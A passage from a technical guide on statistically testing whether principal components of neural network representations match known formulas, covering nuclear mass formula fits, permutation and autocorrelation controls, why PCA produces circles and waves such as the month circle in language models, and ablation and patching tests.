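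Rank correlation compares only the order of the items, so it equals 1 for any two lists that both rise with the mass number A. It can show that a component orders the nuclei by size, but not which formula the component follows.

### Regression on all the terms

When the terms overlap, it is better to fit them together:

score_k(i) = β_0 + β_1 f_1(i) + … + β_m f_m(i) + error

where f_1 to f_m are the formula's basis functions. In the example, A and A^(2/3) together reproduce both components exactly, including the second, which looked unrelated to either. This is the right method when the formula is linear in its coefficients and the claim concerns the formula as a whole.

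The usual summary is R², the share of a score's variance that the fit explains. It rises with every added function, whether or not the function is relevant. With m functions and n items, a fit to random scores has an average R² of m/(n − 1), which is 9% for nine functions and 100 items but 50% for two functions and five nuclei. The remedy is to fit on some items and evaluate the fit on others:

R²_held-out = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ_train)²

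Both sums run over the held-out items, and ȳ_train is the mean of the items used for fitting. A value below zero means the formula predicts worse than that mean does.

An R² for the whole representation weights each component by its variance, so it can be high even when the formula lacks a term. In the example, A alone explains 99.7% of the total variance, although the network also stores A^(2/3) exactly. Listing R² for each component would expose the omission, because A explains almost none of component 2.

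One can also regress a term on the component scores to test whether the representation encodes that term. Regressing a score on the terms instead tests whether the formula accounts for the component. A formula can account for a component perfectly even when some of its terms are missing from the network, so researchers should report which regression they ran.

The fitted coefficients are much less reliable than R². When two terms have correlation r, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), which is 13 for A and A^(2/3). Sree Harsha cites Kirson's study, in which the symmetry coefficient was 22.5 MeV in the simple mass formula and 31.5 MeV once further terms were included. The choice of items also matters. *Constraining the Symmetry Parameters of the Nuclear Interaction* (2012) reports a correlation of about 0.997 between two fitted symmetry coefficients, and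 in its simple model this figure depends only on which nuclei are included in the fit.

Sometimes the data cannot determine a coefficient. Richardson and colleagues fitted a formula with a separate constant for every value of Z and N. Those constants could absorb the entire volume term, reducing its coefficient to zero without changing the predictions. To prevent this, they added a penalty that kept the main coefficients near their values from a simpler fit. The penalty is a sensible way to keep the formula readable, but it determined which of the equivalent solutions the fit produced, so the resulting coefficients are not evidence that a network divides the energy in the same way.

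### Comparing whole subspaces

Canonical correlation analysis, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, compares a group of components with a group of terms from the formula. It finds the weighted sum of component scores and the weighted sum of terms that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds the next most strongly correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are as many pairs as members of the smaller group.

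The canonical correlations between the scores and the terms are the singular values of Q_SᵀQ_F, where the columns of Q_S and Q_F are orthonormal bases for the column spaces of the centred scores and the centred terms. Each correlation is the cosine of a principal angle between these two subspaces, so a correlation of 1 means an angle of zero and a shared direction.

In the example, both canonical correlations are 1 because the two components span the same plane as the two terms. If the network stored only A, and its second component were unrelated to either term, the correlations would be 1 and 0. One-to-one matching gives almost the same result in both cases, a first component close to A and a second that matches neither term, so only the subspace comparison shows whether the network has a surface term.

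This is the appropriate measure for a formula with overlapping terms and for any claim about a plane whose axes are arbitrary. It also works for comparing two training runs, because their rows refer to the same items even though their hidden dimensions do not correspond. Following similar logic, Richardson and colleagues added the first two components of their network's last hidden layer and found that the sum approximates the mass formula, apart from shell effects.

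However, canonical correlations ignore variance. A component with 0.14% of the variance counts as much as one with 99.86%. This helps when the small component contains the surface term but is harmful when it contains noise, so components below the noise floor must be discarded first. The number of dimensions alone can also produce perfect correlations. Centred lists over n items occupy n − 1 dimensions, so p components and q terms must share at least p + q − (n − 1) directions. With 100 items, 60 components and 50 terms, at least 11 canonical correlations equal exactly 1 whatever the network has learned. Even 10 random components and five random terms produce a largest canonical correlation of around 0.5 over 100 items.

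### Fitting curves and searching for formulas

Nonlinear curve fitting can estimate a period or an exponent, which linear regression cannot, and it suits claims about a specific shape, such as a helix or a power law. But even a very close fit can mislead. Fitting c_0 + c_1 A^p to component 1 of the example gives a best exponent of about 0.83 and a correlation with the scores above 0.99999, although the network stores terms with exponents 1 and 2/3 and none with 0.83.

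Scanning a range of exponents or periods is safer than searching from one starting guess. For each candidate value, the researcher fits the remaining weights by linear regression, then plots the error against the candidate values. The data determine the parameter if the plot has a sharp minimum, but if the minimum is flat, a reported value such as 0.83 is close to arbitrary. When the inputs are whole numbers, a scan over periods should start at 2, because shorter periods duplicate longer ones. For example, cosines with periods 10 and 10/9 agree at every integer.

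Symbolic regression goes further and searches over the form of the formula, combining operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. Kitouni and colleagues applied PySR, a program that evolves formulas by mutation and selection, to the scores of their last hidden layer. Using two components, they obtained

E = a_1(−0.09 + 10⁻⁶Z²)[A + 2.5 sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z)] + a_2 0.97^N + b

The new formula's typical error was about 4,600 keV, against 8,000 keV for the mass formula on the same data. This comparison is uneven because the new formula has nine independent constants and the mass formula has five coefficients. Symbolic regression applied directly to the binding energies is a fairer comparison, and it did considerably worse with the same number of free parameters. The network's components therefore made the search easier. However, no known theory contains the new formula's sine term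 or its power of 0.97, and the paper calls the result less interpretable than the mass formula.

Symbolic regression is most useful for generating hypotheses to test on new items when nobody has a formula in mind. It provides weaker evidence that a network contains a particular formula. In the worked example, a search that favors short formulas would probably return A^0.83, which is shorter than the correct sum of two terms and fits almost as well.

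### The best of many pairs

Kitouni and colleagues showed a few component-term pairs with high similarity. Picking the best pairs in this way inflates the apparent agreement. A single random correlation over 100 independent items exceeds 0.20 in size only 5% of the time, but if someone compares 20 components with 10 terms, the largest of the 200 random correlations is typically about 0.3.

A permutation test corrects for the search:

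1. Compute the correlation of every component with every term and record the largest in absolute value.
2. Shuffle the items in the table of terms. Move whole rows, so that the terms keep their correlations with one another.
3. Recompute every correlation and record the new maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the number b of shuffles whose maximum equals or exceeds the original.

The p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). With 200 pairs, a match would need a correlation of roughly 0.36 to reach the 5% level. The maximum should be taken over everything the researcher tried, including all four layers if they looked at four and reported one.

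The five nuclei in the worked example are too few for this test. They can be ordered in 120 ways, and both the original order and its reverse give an absolute correlation of 0.997 between A and A^(2/3). The p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/120, or 1.7%, even for a single pair chosen in advance.

### Neighbouring items are not independent

Shuffling, like the noise floor, treats the items as independent, but nuclei with similar numbers of protons and neutrons have similar properties. Hirsch, Frank and Velázquez, in *Unexpected residual regularities in liquid drop mass calculations*, found that the errors of a detailed mass model oscillate regularly with proton and neutron number. *An introduction to Bootstrap for nuclear physics* (2018) calls the error bars from an ordinary least-squares fit of the mass formula quite unrealistic because their calculation assumes uncorrelated data.

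An approximate formula shows how much this matters. If adjacent items correlate at ρ_x in one list and ρ_y in the other, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, the effective number of independent items is

n_eff ≈ n(1 − ρ_x ρ_y) / (1 + ρ_x ρ_y)

For 118 proton numbers and a correlation of 0.9 between adjacent values in each list, the effective sample size n_eff is about 12. The threshold that a correlation exceeds by chance 5% of the time then rises from 0.18 to about 0.57.

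The permutation test needs a shuffle that keeps neighbours together. One option is to shift a list by a random number of places and wrap the end round to the beginning, but this creates an artificial jump if the list has a strong trend. Another is to shuffle long blocks of adjacent items. *Estimating parameter uncertainty in binding-energy models by the frequency-domain bootstrap* (2017) describes a related method for the errors of the mass formula. An ordinary bootstrap reassigns the errors to nuclei at random, whereas this one accounts for correlations between the errors by converting them into frequency components and resampling the size of each. The same idea can generate artificial scores about as smooth as the real ones, which can then serve as the null model.

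Dependence between neighbouring nuclei also weakens held-out tests. Richardson and colleagues took a leading physical model and corrected its prediction for each nucleus using only the model's errors on nuclei up to two steps away with the same Z or the same N. This reduced the typical error from 279 to 160 keV. A nucleus held out at random usually has such neighbours in the training set, so even a formula with no physical content can predict it by interpolation. Holding out whole blocks of adjacent nuclei is a harder test.

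Other quantities in the data can reveal the held-out answer directly. The energy needed to remove one neutron, called the neutron separation energy, is the difference between two binding energies, so a network trained on it may be able to recover a held-out binding energy. Richardson and colleagues therefore require removing a nucleus's other properties and the neighbouring separation energies from the training set along with its binding energy.

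### Components with similar variances

Rotation between components with nearly equal variances can hide a match. Suppose one component matches a known function A perfectly, and the next has almost the same variance but is unrelated to A. After a 45-degree rotation, both components correlate with A at 0.71, so neither shows the perfect match.

In 1982 the climate scientist Gerald North and his colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that two components should not be interpreted separately if the gap between their variances is no larger than the sampling error. For a variance λ estimated from n independent items, this error is about λ√(2/n), which is 13% of λ for 118 items and about 40% for an effective number of 12. When the gap is too small, one can report the agreement with the pair instead. The two squared correlations with A add up to 1 before and after the rotation, so the multiple correlation,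 which is the square root of that sum, does not change.

### Flexible formulas and convenient ranges

A high R² on new items shows that a formula predicts well, but other formulas may predict equally well. In the example, √A correlates with A^(2/3) at 0.999, slightly more than A does, although √A is neither a volume nor a surface term. Supporting a particular formula therefore requires comparing it with others that have the same number of adjustable parameters.

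Kantamneni and Tegmark compared each helix with 2k + 1 basis functions to a polynomial with 2k + 1 terms by substituting both fits into the model. For addition in GPT-J, the best helix raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21 and the best polynomial by 3.09, while the original vector raised it by 8.34. For integer division by 5, the helix and the polynomial tied at 4.55, so that task provides no evidence for a helix over a polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, where it beat the principal components.

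In another control, they shuffled the numbers before fitting, and the resulting helix had no effect on the output. This shows that the helix cannot fit arbitrary data. However, this test is easier to pass than the polynomial comparison, because shuffling destroys all order, and almost any curve that follows the numbers would do better than one fitted to shuffled numbers.

Competing formulas that agree within the fitted range often give different predictions outside it. A straight line fitted to A^(2/3) at A = 50, 100, 150 and 200 has a typical error of 0.5 on those four points. At A = 250 it predicts 41.5 instead of 39.7, an error of 1.8. Holding out the end of the range is therefore a good way to choose between similar formulas, provided that the network handles the held-out items the same way as the rest.

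The range of data used in a fit can act as a hidden parameter. Kitouni and colleagues fitted their helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one. They restricted N to between 40 and 120 and Z to between 25 and 80, less than half of the values of each, so that a constant radius would fit. For clarity, their detailed example uses a network trained on the output of the mass formula, which gave a cleaner helix than real data. These choices are reasonable for their purpose, which was to change the fitted helix and observe the effect on predictions, but they would be a poor basis for claiming that the embeddings in general form a helix. The fitted helix already has nine independent parameters in three dimensions, and choosing the two ends of the range adds two more.

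Small changes in range can also matter. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a Fourier component of period 2 in the vectors for the integers from 0 to 359, but not when they added one more number. A period of 2 divides 360 evenly but not 361. They acknowledged this sensitivity as a limitation and relied on later interventions to support the period. A researcher without such interventions could choose the range on one training run and test the formula on another, or report how the fit changes as the range widens.

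### A reporting standard

A paper that claims a match between components and a known formula should report:

- **The data:** the layer, the items, the centring and scaling, and the rule for choosing the number of components.
- **Overlap among the terms:** the correlations between the formula's own terms over the same items.
- **Every comparison:** all the component-term correlations, computed from centred lists, with a p-value that accounts for the whole search.
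- **Held-out fit:** R² for each component on items that the fit did not use, and how the researcher selected those items. Adjacent items should be held out in blocks.
- **Groups of components:** canonical correlations or a multiple correlation wherever terms overlap or variances are close.
- **A rival formula:** the same tests on an alternative with as many adjustable parameters, counting any period, exponent or range limit that someone chose after seeing the data.
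- **The full range:** the fit over all available items, even if the formula is meant for only some of them.
- **Repetition:** the result for several training runs, including those without the pattern.

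## Why circles and waves appear in principal components

Researchers who plot principal components often find circles, arches and waves. PCA produces these shapes whenever neighbouring items have similar vectors and the similarity depends only on how far apart the items are, so a close fit to one of them is weaker evidence for a parametric model than it looks. Geneticists and neuroscientists have published warnings about this. In 2026 researchers used the same mathematics to predict that language models represent the months in a circle, based on counts of how often words appear near each other.

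### Closed sequences give exact waves

PCA scores depend only on the dot products between the items' vectors. If X = USVᵀ, the matrix of all dot products is

G = XXᵀ = US²Uᵀ

The columns of U are therefore eigenvectors of G, which means that multiplying G by column k returns the same column multiplied by s_k². This eigenvalue, s_k², is proportional to the variance along component k.

Suppose n items form a closed sequence, as the months do, and the dot product of two items depends only on the number of steps d between them. If we write this dot product as c(d), then c(n − d) = c(d), because the steps can be counted in either direction. The matrix G is then circulant, which means each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

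To find its eigenvectors, try a wave that completes k cycles over the sequence, v_j = cos(θj) with θ = 2πk/n. Entry i of Gv is a sum over all items, weighted by their similarity to item i. The item d steps ahead and the item d steps behind have the same weight c(d), and their two values add up to

cos(θ(i + d)) + cos(θ(i − d)) = 2 cos(θd) cos(θi)

Every such pair contributes a multiple of cos(θi), so the whole sum is also a multiple of cos(θi):

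(Gv)_i = λ_k cos(θi), with λ_k = Σ_d c(d) cos(2πkd/n)

where d runs from 0 to n − 1. The wave is an exact eigenvector. The same steps work for the sine and give the same λ_k, so each sine and cosine pair spans a plane of equal variance, and plotting one against the other puts the items on a circle. There are two exceptions. The wave with k = 0 is constant, and centring removes it. If n is even, the wave with k = n/2 alternates between 1 and −1 and has no sine partner.

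In the worked example from the first section, each of the four vectors has a dot product of 5 with itself, −1 with each neighbour and −3 with the opposite vector. The formula gives λ_1 = 5 + 3 = 8 for the circle and λ_2 = 5 + 1 − 3 + 1 = 4 for the odd-even component. These match the sums of squares found by hand in that section.

The waves follow from symmetry alone, whatever the shape of c, which determines only how much variance each wave explains. If similarity fades gradually with distance, c is large only at small d, where the cosine of a slow wave is still close to 1, so slow waves have large eigenvalues. The cosine of a fast wave changes sign several times over the same distances, so its contributions largely cancel. The slowest pair of waves therefore usually comes first, and a plot of the first two components shows the items in order around a circle.

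### Open sequences give arches

Sequences such as years and proton numbers have two ends. If the dot product depends only on the separation |i − j|, G is a Toeplitz matrix, with constant entries along each diagonal, but the diagonals do not wrap around. Items near an end lack partners on one side, so the pairing argument fails for them. In a long sequence this affects few items, and the eigenvectors are still close to sines and cosines. But they may not complete a whole number of cycles, and they no longer come in pairs of equal variance.

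Typically the first component is about half a wave, running from high at one end to low at the other, and the second is about one full wave. If the scores are cos t and cos 2t, then

cos 2t = 2 cos² t − 1

and the plot is a parabola. Someone might take such an arch as a sign that the network represents two properties of the items, such as size and closeness to the middle. In fact a single position along a line determines both scores. Other pairs of components give loops and figures of eight, and all these plots of one sine wave against another are Lissajous curves.

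### Warnings from genetics and neuroscience

From the late 1970s, the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues mapped the principal components of human gene frequencies and interpreted the gradients as traces of ancient migrations. In 2008, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens argued that similar gradients and waves appear whenever genetic similarity decreases with distance, so they need not reflect any particular migration. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, describe the same problem in studies of many species. They combined PCA with a statistical model of how similarity changes over space to separate the effect of distance from other population structure.

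PCA can produce waves from data with no oscillation in them, which the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn named "phantom oscillations" in 2023. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that smoothness over time or space can cause these waves, as can small shifts between recordings. They add that very different datasets can have nearly the same components, because many different signals share the same slow variation. A more specialized method does not necessarily help, since jPCA, which looks for rotations in neural activity, has found rotations where none existed.

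The effect of shifts is easy to reproduce. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) made a list of 50 random levels, each repeated five times. He then made 1,000 copies and shifted each by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the start. PCA on the copies returned sines and cosines. Over many random shifts, the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them, whatever the original list looked like, so the covariance matrix is nearly circulant.

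*Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (2024) derives a general version for physical systems that look the same from every site of a grid. With enough data, the components are Fourier waves, and the variance of each is the average squared size of that wave in the data. PCA can then locate a phase transition only if those averages are closely related to the quantity that distinguishes the two phases. Only the variances carry information about the physics here, because the components would have the same shape for any system with this symmetry.

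### Random walks

The only structure in a random walk is that each position is close to the previous one. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated the result of applying PCA to such a walk. They did this because researchers had been plotting a network's weights at successive training steps along their first two principal components and noticing that these two components captured most of the variance.

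In a space with many more dimensions than steps, random steps are almost perpendicular. The squared distance between two positions is then proportional to the number of steps between them and depends on nothing else. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein wrote the walk as a Toeplitz matrix equation, replaced the Toeplitz matrix with the circulant matrix it approaches as the walk gets longer, and obtained scores proportional to cos(πkt/n) at step t. The eigenvalues approach

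λ_k = n²/(π²k²)

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, they add up to n²/6, and the share of component k is

6/(π²k²)

This comes to 60.8%, 15.2% and 6.8% for the first three components. The first two account for 76%, which the paper rounds up to 80%. One intermediate formula divides by n(n + 1)/2, the total for an uncentred walk. Dividing by this total would make each share three times too small, but the final result is correct because the paper rescales the shares to add up to 1.

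A simulated random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely followed the predicted Lissajous curves when projected onto its principal components. The first component of a 100-step random walk in 1,024 dimensions explains about 61% of the variance, compared with 1.7% for 100 independent vectors in the same number of dimensions.

Two variations bring the model closer to real networks. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component follows the drift and the others behave like those of a plain random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein report that the variances for ResNet-50, an image classifier, during training resemble this case. In the other variation, the walk is pulled towards the origin, and the pull grows with distance. The components are still waves, but a stronger pull spreads the variance more evenly among them. Once such a walk has settled, the similarity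 between two positions falls by a constant factor for each step between them.

The same caution applies to plots of activations from one layer to the next, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream much as a random walk adds steps. The forum post *The purposeful drunkard* argues that random-walk behaviour in these plots reveals no pattern in how the layers process the data. Although the arch itself is uninformative, the positions of items along it may still carry information. A commenter on the post says that if a process develops in stages, the turning point of the second component tends to mark the midpoint of the development, even when this is far from the midpoint in time.

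### Predicting the circle of months

Engels and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models represent months and weekdays as circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived such circles from the text itself. They began with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. For words i and j, let P_i and P_j be their frequencies and P_ij the frequency with which they occur together. The normalized co-occurrence is

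M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

It is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they occur together more often. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training makes the dot products of the word vectors approximate M. The match is exact if the vectors have enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues. M then takes the place of the similarity matrix G.

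The central assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that P_ij equals P_i P_j times a function of the distance between i and j, so January and February are related in the same way as June and July. Karkada and colleagues checked this on 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The co-occurrence of two months depended mainly on the interval between them and fell roughly exponentially, by about the same factor for each extra month. Months in text therefore have the same kind of similarity as positions in a random walk with a pull towards the origin.

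For an exponential decline around a cycle with many items, the amplitude of the nth wave pair is

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)), with k_n = πn

The cycle has length 2 in these units, and σ is the distance over which the association falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7. With σ = 1, which is six months, a_1² is 2/(1 + π²) = 0.184 and a_2² is 2/(1 + 4π²) = 0.049, so the first pair has about 3.7 times the variance of the second. This ratio lies between 1, for very short-range associations, and 4, for very long-range ones, so an exponential decline cannot explain a circle with ten times the variance of the next pair.

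With only twelve items, the exact formula differs slightly. The variance of each component at n cycles per year is proportional to 1/(1 − 2q cos(2πn/12) + q²), where q = e^(−1/6) is the factor by which association falls per month. For σ = 1, this gives the following shares.

| Cycles per year | Period in months | Components | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 60.7% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 17.5% |
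| 3 | 4 | 2 | 8.9% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2.2% |

A plot of the first two components shows a circle. The third component rises and falls twice per year, and adding it bends the circle into a saddle shaped like a Pringle crisp. Other researchers had already seen this saddle in language models. The calendar's smooth, cyclic association is enough to produce both shapes.

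### Tests on months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from word counts and not from the vectors they were trying to explain, which is the main strength of these tests. The predicted curves for months and for the years 1700 to 2020 looked much like the components of both the Wikipedia word vectors and the activations in Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter language model. When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates followed the predicted Lissajous curves. They judged these matches mainly by comparing plots, so the results are better evidence for the predicted shapes and their order than for how closely the curves fit.

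Years form an open sequence, for which Karkada and colleagues solved the exponential case exactly. In that case, the first wave satisfies tan k = −σk. For σ = 1, k is about 2.03, and the score sin(kx) peaks at x = 0.77 when the sequence is scaled to run from −1 to 1. For the years 1700 to 2020, that point is 1984. This turning point comes only from where the list of years begins and ends, so it is not evidence that something changed in the 1980s.

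Departures from the predicted curve are more informative. The curve formed by the Wikipedia vectors has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the war years that these years don't relate to their neighbours the way other years do. In Gemma 2 2B, years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar vectors because the model processes each digit as a separate token.

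Karkada and colleagues tested the idea in two dimensions using the 48 contiguous US states. States don't lie on a regular grid, so they assumed that association declines exponentially with the distance between the states' centres and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, as do the principal components from three kinds of model. This test is looser than the one on years because they chose the two constants by eye and, for Gemma 2 2B, left out the first component because it mainly separated two-word names such as "New York" from the rest.

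Real co-occurrence matrices also have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, which violates one of the theory's simplifying assumptions. As a result, the theory usually predicted the wrong overall size for the curves, but the predicted periods and relative amplitudes of the waves still appeared correct.

### The circle survives without month pairs

The months still form a circle when word vectors are computed without data on how often months occur together. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the value expected by chance, which makes all 144 month-month entries of M zero, and computed 1,000-dimensional word vectors from the altered matrix. The months were in the right order around the circle, and their dot products closely matched the deleted co-occurrences.

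This is because many other words depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so two adjacent months have similar relations to hundreds of other words. In a simple model of this, the eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so deleting 144 of 625 million entries hardly changes it. The result also depends on the limited number of dimensions. According to the theory, vectors with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce the deleted entries as zeros, whereas vectors with 1,000 dimensions can capture only the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary.

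To check this, they built vectors from a small matrix of only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without any month-month information. The months came out in order, but not when they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead.

The experiment shows that indirect associations are enough to produce a circle. Someone who deleted every sentence that mentions two months, retrained a model and still found a circle therefore could not conclude that the model had worked out the calendar by reasoning.

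### Other symmetries

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extends the theory from cycles to any symmetry group, which is a set of rearrangements that one can combine and undo. If co-occurrence stays the same under all of them, the word vectors consist of entries from the group's irreducible representations, the smallest blocks of functions that the rearrangements mix only among themselves. For shifts around a cycle, each block is a sine and cosine of one period, so the earlier result is a special case.

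They also measured how closely the months form a circle. In a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words, a function of the interval between two months alone explained 87% of the variation in month co-occurrences. Neighbouring months were a median of 31 degrees apart in the first plane and 66 degrees apart in the second, compared with 30 and 60 for a perfect cycle. The average cosine between the predicted and actual positions of a month on the first four components was 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. The shuffled value is well above zero because the researchers rotated each plane to give the best match before measuring.

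The musical example has a richer symmetry. The 24 major and minor chords are related by transposition, which moves a chord up or down, and by inversion, which swaps major and minor. In 371 Bach chorales, a description with 19 free parameters, one for each kind of relation between two chords, explained 82% of the structure in how chords occur near one another. The theory predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords, and the vectors computed from the chorales matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The activations of ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, matched at 0.91. The ChordBERT test is weaker because its prediction used similarities measured in ChordBERT's own activations rather than in the music.

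For stars and other celestial objects, the relevant symmetry is rotation of a sphere, and the waves are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere's surface. Earlier researchers had found that language models place these objects on a sphere according to their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues reanalysed those activations and found the predicted sequence of harmonics in five of seven models. They also computed vectors from four astronomy books, about 131,000 words in total, and obtained an average cosine of 0.55 with the true positions, a modest match but within the range they expected from so little text.

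### Statistics or algorithm

The circle of months is a real feature of the vectors, but finding it in a language model does not show that the model uses it for calendar arithmetic. A word embedding model contains the same circle, even though it is only a table of vectors and has no later layers that could add four months to November.

A linear probe that accurately predicts the year from a model's activations may show only that nearby years have similar vectors, not that the model stores the year as a number. Karkada and colleagues prove in *Symmetry in language statistics* that a linear probe can recover an item's position from the waves, because a weighted sum of sine waves approximates a straight line. On a long sequence, one pair of waves leaves at most about 39% of the variation in position unexplained, and five pairs leave about 11%.

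A model can still compute with a shape that comes from word statistics. Karkada and colleagues believe that models do, and they cite work on modular addition, where counting wraps round as on a clock, and on deciding where to break a line of text. They propose studying why a representation has its shape separately from how the network computes with it. This seems right, since a network could inherit the circle from word statistics and later layers could then learn to rotate it.

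The same paper also reports a result that word pairs cannot explain. When Gemma 2 2B receives "May" without context, the month lies off the circle at every layer, because the word is also a verb. After the words "The month of the year is", it moves towards its place on the circle from layer to layer. The network is using context to distinguish the month from the verb, although this doesn't show that any later computation depends on the circle. Networks trained directly on modular addition also learn sines and cosines, but there the arithmetic is the task, so the circle need not come from the statistics of text.

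### Null models for ordered items

A test that shuffles the items is easy to pass, as it was for the helix in GPT-J. Seven weekdays can be arranged around a circle in 6!/2 = 360 ways, counting rotations and reflections as the same, so random vectors would give the right order about once in 360 attempts. For twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million. A circle in the right order is therefore strong evidence against unordered vectors, but it doesn't rule out vectors that vary smoothly from one item to the next.

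An untrained copy of the network is most useful as a control for years and long numbers, because shared digits make their representations similar even before training. Month names are usually one token each, so for them an untrained copy adds little beyond a comparison with random vectors.

Surrogates with matched smoothness are a much harder test. They are artificial vectors that change from item to item as gradually as the real ones but have no other structure. For an open sequence, one can make them as follows:

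1. Compute the dot products between the real vectors and average them at each separation d.
2. Fit a smooth, steadily falling curve to these averages, such as an exponential. Keep the measured value at d = 0, since every vector also has a part that it shares with no other.
3. Fill a matrix with the values of the curve, factor it as LLᵀ, and multiply L by a matrix of independent random numbers. Each row of the product is one surrogate vector.
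4. Run the same PCA on a few hundred sets of surrogates and compare the quantity of interest, such as the variance at period 10, with its value in the real data.

An easy mistake in the second step is to build the surrogates directly from the average dot products. If the real vectors repeat every ten items, the average is high at a separation of ten. The surrogates would copy that peak, and the test would miss the real period. Fitting a falling curve to the averages avoids this because the curve leaves out the peak.

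For language models, one can also compute M from a large body of text and compare its leading eigenvectors with the model's components. Where the two agree, word statistics are enough to explain the shape, and only the differences need another explanation. The text need not be the model's own training data, which is rarely public. For example, Karkada and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with Wikipedia. For a network trained on a numerical table, the corresponding control is PCA on the table itself.

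### When fast waves come first

Smoothness favours slow waves, so the order of the components is itself a test. The clearest case is a period of 2, which separates even items from odd ones. For a closed sequence with an even number of items, subtracting the two eigenvalue formulas and regrouping the terms gives

λ_1 − λ_(n/2) = Σ_m [c(m) − c(m + 1)] × [sin((2m + 1)π/n)/sin(π/n) − (−1)^m]

where m runs from 0 to n/2 − 1. The ratio of sines is never below 1 in this range, so the second bracket is never negative. If similarity never rises with distance, neither is the first. The period-2 component then cannot have more variance than either component of the slowest wave. If it clearly does, some items must be more alike than others that lie closer together, for example because even numbers resemble other even numbers more than they resemble their odd neighbours.

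The presence of a period-2 component does not by itself rule out similarity that falls steadily with distance. In the four-vector example, similarity falls this way, and the odd-even component still carries 20% of the variance. The margin by which the component exceeds the other waves also matters, because when vectors are nearly independent, all the waves have similar variances and chance can put any of them first. But in long, smooth sequences, even a small period-2 component is surprising. In a random walk over 118 proton numbers, the slowest wave would have about 5,600 times the variance of the period-2 wave. Kitouni and colleagues point to an even-odd split in their proton embeddings when they argue that phantom oscillations do not explain what they found.

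Smoothness in the chosen order cannot explain a leading component that is a fast wave, but data statistics still can. For example, if we number Bach's chords by semitone, the circle of fifths is a fast wave with five cycles per octave. It arises because chords a fifth apart occur together more often than chords a semitone apart, and it becomes a slow wave if we list the chords by fifths. The representations of even and odd numbers could likewise differ if the numbers appear in different contexts in a text or table.

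## Testing whether the network uses the structure

Researchers test whether later layers use a structure such as a circle by changing the vectors during a run and measuring how the output changes. The main ways to change the vectors are to keep only some components, remove a fitted subspace, substitute a fitted curve, or change one of the curve's parameters.

### Keeping only a few components

Truncation keeps the first k components of a layer and discards the rest. If m is the mean vector and the columns of V_k are the first k components, each vector h becomes

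h′ = m + V_k V_kᵀ(h − m)

and the rest of the network runs on h′ without retraining. Kitouni and colleagues did this to their nuclear network and recovered most of its performance. As the four-vector example showed, though, the discarded components can be the ones the network needs, even when the retained ones carry most of the variance.

The simplest control is a random subspace of the same dimension, but it is easy to beat. Ten random directions in a 4,096-dimensional layer keep about 0.2% of the variance on average, so almost any ten directions taken from the data will do better. For a claim about a fitted subspace, such as the one that contains a helix, a fairer control is the same number of principal components, which keep as much variance as possible.

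Success shows that the retained components are sufficient for the inputs tested. The formula may still not describe what the network uses from them, because the same few dimensions may hold other information. The network may also normally use a second copy of the information in the discarded components.

### Removing the fitted subspace

Ablation tests whether the network can do without the structure. For a fitted model h_a = C B(a)ᵀ, the columns of C span the relevant subspace, and P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ projects onto it. Each vector becomes

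h′ = h − P(h − m)

which gives every item the average position within the subspace. Setting the position to zero instead is riskier, because such a vector may be unlike anything the network meets in normal use, and the network may fail for that reason alone.

Removing a few random directions from a large layer usually does no harm, so a better control removes directions that carry about as much variance as the ablated ones. Removing an equal number of principal components from outside the fitted subspace often comes close to this. It also helps to measure performance on an unrelated task. If removing a number helix ruins a model's spelling as well as its arithmetic, the subspace contains more than information about numbers.

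A large drop in performance does not show which of the subspace's contents the network needed. The absence of a drop is not conclusive either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, mention backup components that are inactive in normal runs but take over when an intervention removes another component's signal.

### Substituting the fitted curve

A more direct test of the formula is to patch in the fitted curve's point for another number, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with their helix. Replacing the whole vector tests whether the formula is sufficient. Replacing only the part inside the fitted subspace is a different test, because the rest of the vector still comes from the original number and may conflict with the patch.

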